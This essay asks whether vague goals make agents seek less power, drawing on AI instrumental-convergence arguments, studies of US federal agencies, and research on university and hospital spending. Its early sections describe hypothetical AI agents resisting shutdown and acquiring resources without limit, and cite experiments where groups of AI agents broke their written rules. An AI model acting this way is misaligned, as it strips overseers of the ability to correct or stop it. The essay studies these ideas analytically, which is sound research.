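# Does an ambiguous goal make an agent seek less power?

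## What goal ambiguity and power seeking mean

A goal is ambiguous when it leaves something unsettled. Power seeking means gathering money, control and other means that would help with almost any goal. Scholars of public administration have long written about vague missions, and since about 2008 some AI researchers have argued that capable machines will tend to seek power. Together, these subjects raise the practical question of whether an agent with a vaguer goal seeks less power than one with a sharp goal.

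Suppose the founders of one organization tell its managers to make as much money as possible, and the founders of another tell its managers to promote excellence. The profit goal gives managers a reason to seek money, but also a reason to stop spending on a project that costs more than it brings in. The goal of excellence sets no such limit, because there is always a better laboratory to build. The economist Howard Bowen described universities this way in *The Costs of Higher Education* (1980), whose five laws appear on the web page *Bowen’s Rule (Bowen’s Law; Bowen’s Revenue Theory of Cost)*. He wrote that universities pursue excellence, prestige and influence, and that in this pursuit there is "virtually no limit to the amount of money an institution could spend". So, according to Bowen, each university raises all the money it can and spends all it raises. His laws don't compare universities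 with firms, so they don't show which gathers more. But if they are right, an institution can have a vague goal and still seek money without limit.

### Power and instrumental convergence

Power here means the ability to bring about many different outcomes, through resources, open options, influence or continuing to operate. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) defines power more precisely, saying that an agent has more of it when it can choose among a wider range of probabilities for how things turn out. Money usually widens that range, and so does survival, since a destroyed agent can no longer affect anything.

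Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as resources and survival, help with a wide range of final goals (the things an agent values for their own sake), so agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems would have such "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot that only plays chess. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It also has a reason to acquire energy and matter, which help with chess as they do with nearly everything. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds computing power and money for chess books and tutors to the things the robot has reason to acquire, and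 extends the argument to robbing banks.

The name and the standard wording come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise their chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with much else they want, not because they feel an urge to file. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, later proved that most goals favour keeping options open, for idealized agents in certain environments.

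Bostrom's wording combines the claim that power would be useful to an agent with the claim that the agent will pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the two. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The chess robot would rob one because it has no other values that would stop it.

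Whether pursuing power harms anyone is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on degree. Working for a monthly salary is a harmless way to pursue money. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad thinks nobody has yet shown that agents would do this. Tarsney adds that one agent can gain power without another losing it. If a group of friends will accept any pizza topping that any of them suggests, each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. They become rivals when they want different toppings and won't give way.

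A vague goal probably does little to change how useful power is to an agent. A university that aims for excellence can use money whatever excellence turns out to mean. If ambiguity matters, it more likely changes whether the agent seeks power, how far it goes to get it, or who ends up deciding.

### Five kinds of ambiguity

People use "vague" for several different gaps in a goal, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect. In *A conceptual framework for analysis of goal ambiguity in public organizations*, Rainey and Jung reviewed earlier authors' observations of public agencies and found both good and bad effects of ambiguity.

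A goal can be ambiguous because its measure of success is vague. For example, a landlord and a tenant may agree that the tenant will keep the garden nice, though neither can say when the tenant has met that goal. The vagueness could hold spending down, since the tenant can't prove that a new mower would make the garden nicer, or it could just as well push spending up, since nobody can prove that the garden is already nice enough. The universities Bowen describes spend more.

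Plural goals are several goals with no stated rate for trading one against another. For example, a family might want a holiday that is restful, sunny and fun for the children without having worked out how much rest is worth how much sun. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank shows that a second goal can restrain power seeking, but only because that goal, fairness, counts against robbery. The family's wishes all cost money, so adding another makes a bigger budget more useful. Whether any goal rules out a way of getting resources therefore matters more than the number of goals.

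A modest goal isn't necessarily ambiguous. Someone who goes out to buy a dozen eggs has a clear goal, even though any dozen will do. Modest goals often need only modest means, but Bostrom gives a counterexample. His agent has the goal of making 32 paperclips and always picks the option with the highest expected score. After making them, it can still raise the probability that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking and acquires more resources to check with. Each round adds less than the one before, but if checking sacrifices nothing the agent values and no other action scores higher, it never stops. Asking for fewer paperclips wouldn't fix this, because the problem is how the agent chooses.

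A modest agent may also want a different kind of power from a demanding one, as an example from Tarsney shows. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. A modest agent that would be happy with nine of the ten outcomes prefers the first position, because it can rule out the bad outcome and be certain to be happy, while the second gives it only an 11/12 chance. A demanding agent that would be happy with just one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Neither position is simply more powerful than the other. The modest agent wants protection against the bad outcome, which can take a lot of resources to secure.

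An agent has an unknown goal when there is a right answer about what it should pursue but the agent doesn't know it. A guest buying a wedding present for a couple whose taste is a mystery is in this position. The guest can ask them, and people who design artificial agents find this kind of ambiguity attractive because it makes an agent willing to ask. But a guest who can't ask yet may do well to hold on to the cash, which will be useful whatever the couple turn out to like. Option value is the value of keeping choices open until one learns which is best. The same ignorance can make an agent both more willing to take correction and more eager to hold resources.

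Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked, without treating them as equally good. Suppose a person can't rank two job offers, one abroad and one near ageing parents, and still can't after the employer abroad adds a hundred pounds a year. If the offers had been equally good, the extra money would have made the job abroad better. An agent with gaps like this might see no reason to give anything up to move from one option to the other, even where the other would give it more control. It still has to act, however, and its choice may end up depending on habit or someone else's persuasion.

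### Dampened, unchanged or relocated

Ambiguity may make an agent seek less power. An agent with competing values, or with no reason to maximize a score, would have less use for resources such as a bank's money. Supporting this explanation would require showing that agents with ambiguous goals gather less power than agents with clear goals, when their abilities and circumstances are similar. It would also require checking that the power they didn't gather hadn't gone to someone else.

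A simple reading of instrumental convergence suggests that ambiguity may not affect power seeking. If resources help with nearly any goal, it shouldn't much matter which goal an agent has or how clearly it is stated. This view would be supported if agents gathered about as many resources under ambiguous goals as under clear ones. If they gathered more under ambiguous goals, as the story about excellence suggests they might, that would be even stronger evidence against the idea that ambiguity dampens power seeking.

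The remaining possibility is relocation, where a danger falls in one place and reappears in another. A stated goal may not settle a choice, but somebody or something still has to. Omohundro gave an early example of a chess robot whose designers also want it to play checkers. Each time it acts, it has to weigh one game against the other. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to resolve such conflicts and write the result down as a utility function, a numerical score for every outcome, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere it likes better. Once the robot has resolved the conflict, its goal is no longer ambiguous, but the robot has chosen how much each game counts instead of its designers.

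The pressure on an agent to make its preferences consistent may not be so strong. Bostrom notes that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little by leaving them alone if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, and something similar may hold for preferences. In organizations, a manager usually fills the gaps in the stated goal by using discretion, meaning room to choose without breaching that goal. If ambiguity relocates power seeking, one agent would show restraint while another accumulates power, as when a modest agency has a contractor that grows rich. Another sign would be a change in behaviour when the manager or the default rule changes but the stated goal does not. An observer who watches only the original agent could easily mistake relocation for dampening.

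### Organizations as evidence

Human organizations are worth looking at here, partly because they can be agents themselves. The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, counts an entity as an agent if it has something that works as beliefs about the world and as goals, and can act on both. List argues that firms, universities, churches and states can meet this definition because social scientists can't explain what they do without treating them as agents, even when the members disagree about what the group is for. Kuipers (2012) says that people already share the world with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations. Organizations also act on their goals for decades and keep accounts, which gives them a longer record than any AI system has.

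But organizations consist of people with their own goals. An executive may turn down a profitable crime because the company would keep the profit and the executive would go to prison. Courts, competitors and customers also constrain organizations. Bostrom allows that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents that face rivals of similar power, and Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts much less in a world of many rivals than it does for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. So if a charity with a vague mission stays small, its auditors may be a bigger reason than its vagueness. People's private goals can also make an organization grow. When a department head seeks more staff to get a higher salary, the resulting growth is little evidence about the organization's goal.

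The choice of organizations also matters. The AI researcher Katja Grace has argued that corporations' track record is a reason to doubt the basic case for AI risk. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that the US and Chinese governments are much larger and more powerful than any company, and that the largest risks should come from the most powerful bodies.

Findings about human organizations do not automatically apply to organizations of machines. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) argues for an organization theory fitted to the traits of language-model agents. In the experiments in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), groups of AI agents reached more efficient outcomes than single agents, but they behaved less ethically and departed further from their written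 rules of behaviour. It is not yet clear how far such groups fail in the way human organizations do. But the experiments show that putting agents into an organization can change their conduct, so conclusions about a group may not hold for a single agent.

These different cases can be compared by asking what is ambiguous, what settles the choice when the stated goal does not, and whether anyone measured the acquisition of resources or control or only inferred it. For the robot with two games, the goal leaves out how much chess is worth relative to checkers, and the robot's own reasoning fills that in. Its acquisition of resources is only inferred, because nobody had built the robot. Research on real organizations can measure such acquisition, though it has had trouble measuring the ambiguity itself. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, observed that the literature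 made many claims about how vague government goals are and how much this matters, but that few researchers had measured the vagueness to test them.

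## US federal agencies with vague missions

US federal agencies all answer to the same president and Congress, but some have much vaguer missions than others. An office that issues passports can count them, while a diplomat can't easily measure good relations with France. Agencies report their budgets and staff numbers, so in principle it should be easy to check whether those with vaguer missions gain more money and staff. Most researchers have instead asked whether these agencies do their jobs worse.

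### How to score a vague mission

Researchers used to measure vagueness by asking managers whether their organization's goals were clear. *Consequences of goal ambiguity in public organizations* (Chun and Rainey, 2009) notes that public managers rated their goals as clear as private managers did, though experts had said for decades that government goals were vaguer. The experts may have been wrong, or people may get used to vague goals and stop noticing.

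Chun and Rainey measured goal ambiguity in 115 agencies by scoring documents rather than opinions. They treated a goal as ambiguous to the extent that it left room for interpretation. Lee's *The Political Environment of Public Organizations* (2006) and Jung's *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies* (2009), two dissertations that built on their work, describe the four scores.

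Mission comprehension ambiguity is how hard a mission statement is to understand. Chun and Rainey scored it with the Gunning Fog Index, a readability formula that penalizes long sentences and long words. The index measures how easy a statement is to read more than how clearly it defines an agency's purpose, so a mission to "do good" would score very well despite specifying almost nothing.

Directive ambiguity is how much room the law leaves an agency to decide what to do. The score is the pages of rules the agency has issued divided by the pages of statute it administers, on the theory that vague laws need more rules to fill them in. The average was about five pages of rules for each page of law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace hazards, had 62, so far above every other agency that Lee excluded it when analysing this score.

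An agency has high evaluative ambiguity when its measures of success are vague. A 1993 law required each agency to publish performance indicators, and an agency's ambiguity score is the percentage of its indicators that were subjective or that counted work done instead of results. For example, a job-training office can report how many people finish the course or how many find jobs, and only the second is a result. Scores ranged from about 6% to 94% and averaged 55%. The law pressed agencies to use objective indicators of results, so an agency that still used other kinds probably had trouble finding better ones.

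Priority ambiguity means having several goals that are hard to rank. Chun and Rainey counted each agency's long-term goals and annual targets, put the two counts on a common scale and averaged them. But this average doesn't show whether anyone has ranked the goals. An agency with twenty goals in strict order would score as more ambiguous than an agency with three conflicting goals.

The evaluative score has the best support. A second coder working independently produced nearly the same scores (a correlation of 0.91), and for 24 agencies the scores correlated at 0.52 with a government auditor's grades for lack of clarity. The directive score correlated at only 0.29 with another measure of the same thing. It is the ratio of rules to laws, which the political scientist Kenneth Meier devised in 1980 to measure how much power agencies had, reasoning that vague statutes leave officials more policy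 to make. A high score might therefore indicate either a vague law or a powerful agency, so the score is poorly suited to testing whether vague laws lead to powerful agencies.

To separate vagueness from other differences between agencies, Chun and Rainey also recorded each agency's age, staff and complexity of work. They noted whether it was in a cabinet department, whether it regulated anyone, how many interest groups made demands on it, and how much of its money came from government instead of paying customers. Agencies that relied more on government money had higher directive, evaluative and priority ambiguity. This makes sense if agencies can judge partly from sales how well they are doing.

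### Vaguer goals and worse performance

A second study, *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* (Chun and Rainey, 2005), compared the ambiguity scores with federal employees' ratings of their agencies' managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and quality of work in a 2000 survey. According to Jung's summary, agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity did worse on all four measures, while those with more priority ambiguity did worse only on managerial effectiveness. Agencies whose mission statements were harder to read by the Fog Index did better on managerial effectiveness and customer service, which probably reflects a weakness in the index rather than a benefit of unclear mission statements.

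These are correlations with employees' opinions. Employees who can't tell whether their agency is succeeding might rate it poorly even if it does excellent work.

Jung's own tests relied less on such opinions. They covered 767 federal programmes that the White House budget office had assessed with a standard questionnaire, the Program Assessment Rating Tool. Jung scored each programme on the share of its goals without a concrete target, the share listed as both annual and long-term without explaining the difference, and the share of its indicators that measured output instead of outcomes. Federal support for Howard University, for instance, had a goal for the number of full-time students but no target number. The Border Patrol listed the number of staff deployed as both an annual and a long-term goal.

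On all three measures, vaguer programmes got lower assessment scores. Part of this was almost guaranteed, because the questionnaire asked whether a programme had a limited number of specific goals. Lee used those same questions to check that Chun and Rainey's scores measured ambiguity. Jung's better test compared 97 agencies by how far their programmes had achieved their own goals. The vaguer agencies achieved less, though any agency can improve on this measure by setting easier targets. In *Extending the theory of goal ambiguity to programs*, Jung says such tests are rare because few measures work across very different programmes.

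There is decent evidence that US federal agencies with vague goals tend to perform worse. This doesn't show that they seek less power, because an agency can perform badly and still have an enormous budget.

### Why officials might work less hard

*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999), by the economists Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole, offers a possible explanation for the poor performance. Officials rarely get large bonuses for good results. They work partly for their reputations, because an official who looks talented can expect promotion or a better job elsewhere. Outsiders have to guess how talented an official is from results, which also depend on effort and luck.

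In the simplest version of the model, a result is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and not even the official knows how talented he or she is. If talent and luck vary equally, outsiders who see a result one point better than expected attribute half a point to talent and the rest to luck. An extra point of effort therefore raises the official's reputation by half a point, and the official works harder until the burden of more effort outweighs that gain. Outsiders expect this effort and allow for it, so it doesn't mislead them, but an official who worked less than they expected would seem less talented.

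Now suppose the official has several missions that all draw on the same talent, with separate luck in each. Outsiders look at all the results together, so each one counts for less. If T is the variance of talent, L is the variance of luck and n is the number of missions, an extra point of effort on any mission raises the official's reputation by T / (nT + L) points. With T and L equal, that is 1/2 for one mission, 1/3 for two and 1/5 for four. The official therefore has less reason to improve any one result, and if the burden on the official depends on total effort, total effort falls as missions are added. This happens even though outsiders learn more about the official's talent from several results than from one.

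The discussion so far has assumed that outsiders know which missions the official is working on. They don't when the mission is what Dewatripont and colleagues call "fuzzy." A bad result might mean that the official lacks talent or was concentrating on something else, and a good result might be luck on a task the official wasn't working on. Outsiders can therefore infer even less about the official's talent from any result, which gives the official even less reason to work for a good one.

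Dewatripont and colleagues connected this with the political scientist James Q. Wilson's observation that agencies with clear missions tend to get more autonomy. An overseer can leave officials alone and look at the results if concern for reputation already makes them work, but otherwise has more reason to prescribe procedures and check that officials follow them.

Tirole returned to the subject in *Socially Responsible Agencies* (2023), which considers whether independent bodies such as central banks and competition authorities should take on wider social aims. Tirole warned that new aims could make such bodies harder to hold to account and threaten their independence. Suppose a competition authority may block a merger only if it would raise prices. Outsiders can check its predictions against later prices. If it must also consider jobs and carbon emissions, it can justify either approving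 or blocking almost any merger. This wider discretion gives the authority more power at first. But politicians may object to unelected officials weighing jobs against emissions and decide to make those choices themselves.

The evidence fits the model's prediction about effort reasonably well, but it also fits other explanations. Jung and Rainey (2011), in *Organizational goal characteristics and public duty motivation in U.S. federal agencies*, found that employees of agencies with vaguer goals were less likely to say that their duty as public employees motivated them to do a good job. The finding rests on a single survey question, but it suggests that vague goals may discourage people who aren't thinking about their reputations.

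The model also lets officials choose only how hard to work, not how much money to ask for. An official who gets little credit for results might instead put effort into winning a bigger budget, which everyone can see.

### Do vague agencies gather more money and staff?

In his classic account of acquisitive agencies, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen argued that officials try to make their agency's budget as large as possible because their salary, prestige and patronage tend to rise with it. They often succeed because the agency is the only supplier of its service and knows its own costs, while the legislature can only accept or reject what the agency offers.

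Suppose each inspection costs an agency $6. The legislature values the first inspection at about $10, and the value of each additional one falls by $1 for every thousand carried out. A legislature that knew all this would buy 4,000 inspections for $24,000, because any more would be worth less than they cost. The agency in Niskanen's model instead offers 8,000 inspections for $48,000, or nothing. Together they are worth exactly $48,000 to the legislature, so it has no reason to refuse. The agency ends up twice as big as it should be, without lying about the cost of an inspection.

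A vague mission should make it easier for an agency to get a larger budget, because a legislature that can't tell how much good the agency has done can't easily dispute the cost. So if Niskanen was right that agencies try to maximize their budgets, agencies with vague missions should probably be bigger than those with clear ones, other things being equal.

Chun and Rainey found no significant relationship between an agency's number of employees and its directive, evaluative or priority ambiguity. In Lee's analysis of the same agencies, staff numbers had correlations of -0.09, 0.00 and 0.23 with the three scores. The last means that agencies with more goals tended to have somewhat more staff, but this link disappeared when Lee accounted for their other characteristics. However, the staff numbers are for 1997, before the agencies published most of the documents used to score them, so we can't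 tell from them whether vague agencies later grew faster.

Very few studies seem to track both goal ambiguity and the acquisition of power over time. Jung included budget increases, but as a possible cause of clearer goals, reasoning that extra money makes it easier for staff to work out what they should be doing. This doesn't test whether vague programmes later win more money. Chun and Rainey found that older agencies had more goals, which may hint that politicians expand agencies' mandates over the years. However, Lee no longer found the link with age after adding measures of political attention to the analysis.

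Niskanen's theory has also done poorly in more direct tests. André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected many of these tests in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), and the evidence that agencies ask for more money was stronger than the evidence that they get it. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap, in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (1989), found that a federal agency's growth did little for its employees' salaries, which removes one of the main motives for seeking growth. Julie Dolan, in *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002), found that senior federal executives wanted less spending than the general public in most policy areas.

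In a chapter of Blais and Dion's book, Niskanen partly conceded the point, accepting that officials care less about the total budget than about the part they can spend as they like after covering the minimum cost of what the legislature expects. This part is close to slack, meaning resources beyond what an organization needs to meet its current targets. Vagueness may matter more on this revised view, because nobody can tell how much of an agency's budget is slack without knowing what its mission requires.

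An agency that works less hard doesn't necessarily acquire less. It could keep all its money, or even use its poor results to argue for more. The evidence gives little reason to think that vague missions make American agencies unusually large, and no reason to think that they make agencies seek less power.

### Who gains control

Budgets may be a poor measure of power seeking. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), Wilson argued that agencies often care more about autonomy than about size, and will turn down new work that would bring them rivals, critics or a confused sense of purpose. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for decades, resisted taking on drug enforcement although it would surely have meant more agents and more money. An official like this still cares about power, because undisputed control of an agency's own jurisdiction is a kind of power that budgets and headcounts don't measure.

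Vagueness can help or hurt an agency that wants this kind of control. Wilson also thought that unclear directives often give administrators more political power. Lee uses this to explain Chun and Rainey's odd finding that agencies facing more interest groups had issued fewer pages of rules for each page of law. Their officials may have preferred to leave the law vague and keep their options open. Another possible explanation Lee gives is that these agencies hand out benefits to groups that legislators care about, so the legislators wrote detailed laws in the first place.

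There is better evidence that vague agencies attract attention from Congress, the president and the press. Lee measured this attention for each agency in 1997, using data such as the Congressional Record, presidential documents, newspaper articles and the number of political appointees. With other characteristics held constant, an agency one standard deviation higher in overall attention was 0.30 standard deviations higher in evaluative ambiguity and 0.38 higher in priority ambiguity. Attention was not reliably linked to directive ambiguity.

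Political attention, such as a mention in the Congressional Record, isn't the same as control. It's also unclear which comes first, the vagueness or the interference. In the model of Dewatripont and colleagues, a vague mission gives overseers a reason to interfere. Lee thinks interference produces the vagueness, because politicians who want different things each add goals. One of Lee's results supports this explanation. The link between congressional attention and extra goals was weaker at agencies that were run by a board, had heads with fixed terms, or had to balance the political parties in their leadership. All of these arrangements make an agency's leaders harder to pressure. But they didn't reliably weaken the link with presidential attention, which is strange because Congress mostly uses them to limit presidents' influence.

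Control may also move upwards inside an agency. *목표 모호성이 관료주의문화에 미치는 영향* (Chun, 2004), a study of bureaucratic culture, analysed the answers of 25,814 officials at 32 US federal agencies. Officials reported more centralized decisions at agencies with more directive or priority ambiguity. They reported more red tape at agencies with more of either kind, and at those with more evaluative ambiguity. If those reports are accurate, the people at the top get most of the freedom to interpret a vague mission, while those below them face more red tape.

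Agencies pass some of their money and discretion to outside bodies. Of the 767 programmes that Jung studied, 362 worked mainly by giving grants to states, universities and other organisations or by funding research. When Congress gives such a programme a vague goal, the recipients may decide much of what the goal means, and the agency's staff numbers don't include their growth.

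## Universities and hospitals without a profit goal

Universities receive many of those federal grants, and according to Howard Bowen they could find a use for any amount. Bowen, who had led a college and two universities, set out his revenue theory of cost in 1980. He thought that a university raises whatever money it can and then discovers what it needs, rather than working out its needs first, as people usually assume.

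### A goal that nobody can finish

Martin, Hill and Waters (2012), in *Baumol and Bowen Cost Effects in Research Universities*, trace the theory to Bowen's five laws. The first four, described earlier, are that universities pursue excellence, prestige and influence without limit, and raise and spend all the money they can. The fifth is that their spending therefore keeps rising.

If a university wanted only to teach 5,000 students to a fixed standard, and already did so, it might have no use for a million-dollar donation except to cut its fees. A university that wants excellence could use the money to hire a better historian, who would then want a better library. Bowen was critical of some of this spending. Kimball, in *Cost Escalation in U.S. Higher Education*, quotes his remark that high-minded goals give a university "a sort of hunting license" for money, some of which then goes on lavish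 buildings and layers of administrators.

Excellence is both a vague goal and an endless one, and the endlessness matters more here. A couple who want a nice wedding may struggle to say what would make it nice, but they'll stop spending on it once they are married. A mining company that wants to dig up as much gold as possible has a clear goal but no reason to stop. Vagueness probably helps a university keep asking for money, but even a precise standard of excellence wouldn't hold spending down if the standard rose every year.

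Another reason the pursuit of prestige has no end is that a university's prestige depends on what other universities have. If every university builds a new laboratory, none gains on the others, but any university that doesn't build one falls behind. The economist Ronald Ehrenberg compared this to an arms race, and compared administrators to cookie monsters because they seek all the resources they can get.

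The goal does restrain universities in one respect. Archibald and Feldman (2006), in *Explaining Increases in Higher Education Costs*, point out that selective universities have waiting lists, so they could charge more and still fill every place. They don't, because higher fees might drive away some of their best applicants. Archibald and Feldman therefore suggest a weaker version of Bowen's law, in which universities raise all the money they can without damaging their main objective. This restraint probably affects only tuition, since universities always welcome a bigger donation.

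### Rising revenue or rising wages?

The main rival to Howard Bowen's theory is cost disease, which William Baumol and William Bowen (no relation) described in the 1960s. Technology lets factories make more per worker and pay their workers more, so universities have to raise pay too or lose their staff. But a professor still needs an hour to give an hour-long lecture, so the cost of educating each student goes up.

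If cost disease explains the rise in universities' costs, they are paying more to provide the same services. Howard Bowen's explanation, that universities acquire more resources because they can, is much closer to power seeking.

Bowen relied on the history of American spending per student. Adjusted for inflation, it was roughly flat in the 1930s and 1940s, doubled between 1950 and 1970 as public funding rose sharply, and then fell slightly until the early 1980s. Archibald and Feldman reply that cost disease could also explain the fall, because manufacturing productivity grew more slowly in the 1970s and the pay of highly educated workers dropped.

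They compared universities with other industries instead. If costs had risen because of something peculiar to universities, the price of dentistry would have followed the same path only by coincidence. They took price indexes for 69 categories of goods and services, divided the years from 1949 to 1994 into four-year periods, and measured how closely each price had moved with the cost per student. Of the 20 closest categories, 18 were services, including dentists, doctors and lawyers. The probability of getting at least 18 by chance was about 0.0003.

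This is good evidence that cost disease affects universities, but it doesn't rule out Bowen's theory, which Archibald and Feldman admit they couldn't test directly. In their figures, real cost per student rose to 2.7 times its starting level over the whole period, while prices in the 20 closest categories rose to 1.9 times theirs on average. Something seems to have raised universities' costs faster than the prices of similar services, and Bowen's theory might explain part of this.

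Martin and colleagues tried to measure cost disease and the Bowen effect together. They used data on 137 public and 58 private research universities from 1987 to 2011 to estimate how cost per student depended on enrolment, staffing, pay and the previous year's revenue. They then divided the increase in cost between the two effects, after allowing for changes in teaching and research and for savings that universities had spent elsewhere. They counted pay growth that changes in staffing couldn't explain as cost disease. The Bowen effect included the rest of the pay growth, extra administrators and other professional staff, weak governance, and spending that followed higher revenue.

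| Universities and period | Bowen effects | Cost disease | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 1987–2005 | 51% | 23% | 26% |
| Private, 1987–2005 | 43% | 20% | 37% |
| Public, 2008–2011 | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| Private, 2008–2011 | 64% | 26% | 10% |

Bowen expected universities to restrain themselves when money was tight. After the 2008 financial crisis, Bowen effects made up a smaller share of cost increases at public universities, as he expected, but a larger share at private ones.

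The results also depend heavily on what counts as a Bowen effect. If all pay growth counts as cost disease, the two effects are equal at private universities from 1987 to 2005, and cost disease is larger at public universities. Martin and Hill (2013), in *Involuntary and Voluntary Cost Increases in Private Research Universities*, found $5.80 of Bowen effects for every dollar of cost disease from 1987 to 2008, compared with about $2 in the table for nearly the same years. Much of the gap is probably because Martin and Hill counted extra faculty per student as a Bowen effect, while the 2017 revision of the paper with Waters counted extra tenure-track faculty as an investment in research.

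A Bowen effect is a cost that universities chose to bear, and they may not have chosen it for the sake of excellence. Private research universities had 1.7 administrators and other nonacademic professionals for each tenure-track professor in 1987, and 2.5 in 2008. Martin and Hill find this a strange way to pursue academic excellence, and they doubt that undergraduate education improved. They suspect that staff used some of the money to make their own jobs easier, though they accept that more staff per student could also mean better quality. If Martin and Hill are right, the stated goal left managers a lot of discretion, and managers used it to serve their own interests.

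Blanchard and Donahue's preliminary draft, *The Cost of Public Higher Education in America* (2020), found less support for either theory at 153 public research universities from 2001 to 2018. Average faculty pay fell by about 3% in real terms and the number of degrees per professor rose, the opposite of what cost disease predicts. After the financial crisis, 10% more revenue was associated with about 3% more spending per student the following year, but before the crisis there was no significant link. This fits poorly with Bowen's theory, which should hold best when money is plentiful.

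### Is the theory circular?

A nonprofit organization can make a profit but can't distribute it to the people who control it, so in the long run it spends roughly what it receives. The theory that revenue determines a university's spending might therefore only restate that the two are roughly equal. Kimball reports that many economists have dismissed the theory as circular, or as getting cause and effect backwards, since universities might raise more money because they have found good things to spend it on.

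Archibald and Feldman think Bowen meant something less trivial, that revenue drives the cost per student and that need and technology matter much less. This could turn out to be false, for example if universities responded to a windfall by teaching more students at the same cost each. Martin and colleagues try to establish the direction of cause by using the previous year's revenue to predict spending. But revenue can come before spending without causing the wish to spend, just as a family saves up for a car because it already wants one. Blanchard and Donahue concede that their own result may partly reflect a similar connection between one year's revenue and the next year's spending.

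Kimball defends Bowen's theory in a different way. Some university leaders say they seek quality, not prestige. Kimball thinks Bowen could accept this, because the pursuit of quality is also endless and spending still doesn't depend on need. Kimball seems right about motives, but this doesn't show that extra revenue causes extra spending. Kimball thinks nobody has proved either Bowen's theory or cost disease.

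### Hospitals and a public windfall

A better test would use a change in revenue unrelated to what the organization wanted to buy. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) used a change in hospital financing that plausibly met this condition. The change greatly increased public spending intended to improve medical care for the poor, and it affected nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals.

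Nonprofit hospitals responded to the financial incentives of the new payments as strongly as for-profit hospitals did. If a charitable mission weakened the pursuit of money, they should have responded less. Duggan concluded that the people running nonprofit hospitals were no more altruistic than those running for-profit ones. The extra spending did not seem to improve the health of poor patients.

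Government hospitals were the exception, and Duggan attributes this to their soft budget constraint, meaning that somebody else will cover their losses. Whoever covers the losses can usually take the gains as well. If a county makes up a hospital's deficit every year and the hospital wins a new grant, the county can cut its own contribution by the same amount, so the hospital has little reason to seek the grant. A government hospital's mission is probably about as vague as a nonprofit hospital's, so the difference between them more likely comes from who controls the budget.

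Duggan and other researchers later studied what happens when private owners take over public hospitals. The hospitals still existed to treat the sick, but admissions fell by 8.5% and full-time staff by about 8%, according to Stanford FSI's *Study: When public hospitals go private, low-income patients lose*. Managers were among those who lost their jobs.

### Money that nonprofits keep

Many universities save some of the money they raise, so Bowen's claim that they spend all of it isn't literally true. An endowment is a fund of cash and investments that can pay for present or future expenses. Even unspent, it is a form of power, because an organization can use it for many different things unless donors have restricted it.

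Charles Eliot, president of Harvard from 1869 to 1909, deliberately pursued this kind of accumulation. He wanted as much "free money" as possible, meaning unrestricted endowment, and predicted that the universities with the most of it would outcompete the others. He also held that a university should always run a deficit, because a deficit justifies asking for more money. By 1920 Harvard had the largest endowment of any university, and it has kept that position since. Kimball says that about 500 colleges and universities ran their first fundraising campaigns over the following decade.

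Universities may also save for more innocent reasons. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann considered several in 1990, including the need for a financial buffer to maintain services in bad years. But he also suggested that managers might build up an endowment to get a light workload and a secure job. Raymond Fisman and Glenn Hubbard studied the buffer explanation in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments* and related work. In their model, donors weigh the safety that savings provide against the risk that managers will misuse the money. As the model predicts, nonprofits held larger endowments when their revenue was uncertain, when they had few other sources of finance, and when their fixed costs were high.

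Core, Guay and Verdi (2006), in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, studied what happens when a nonprofit saves more than predicted. They used the tax returns of 8,727 American nonprofits from 1992 to 2001, mostly in health and education. They predicted each organization's ratio of endowment to yearly expenses from its size, access to debt, revenue variability, industry and state, and counted any endowment above the prediction as excess.

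Core and colleagues concluded that managers were using excess endowments partly for their own benefit. Nonprofits in the top quarter for excess endowment devoted about 1.8 percentage points less of their spending to their charitable programmes and paid their chief executives about 8% more. This suggests that donors weren't giving these managers more money because they watched them closely and trusted them. The excess also doesn't look like a fund for future growth, which should shrink as the organization grows. Of the nonprofits that entered the top quarter, 62% were still there five years later, while the comparable figure for companies with excess cash was 39%. Nonprofits whose excess persisted didn't expand their programmes or their buildings and equipment significantly faster over two years.

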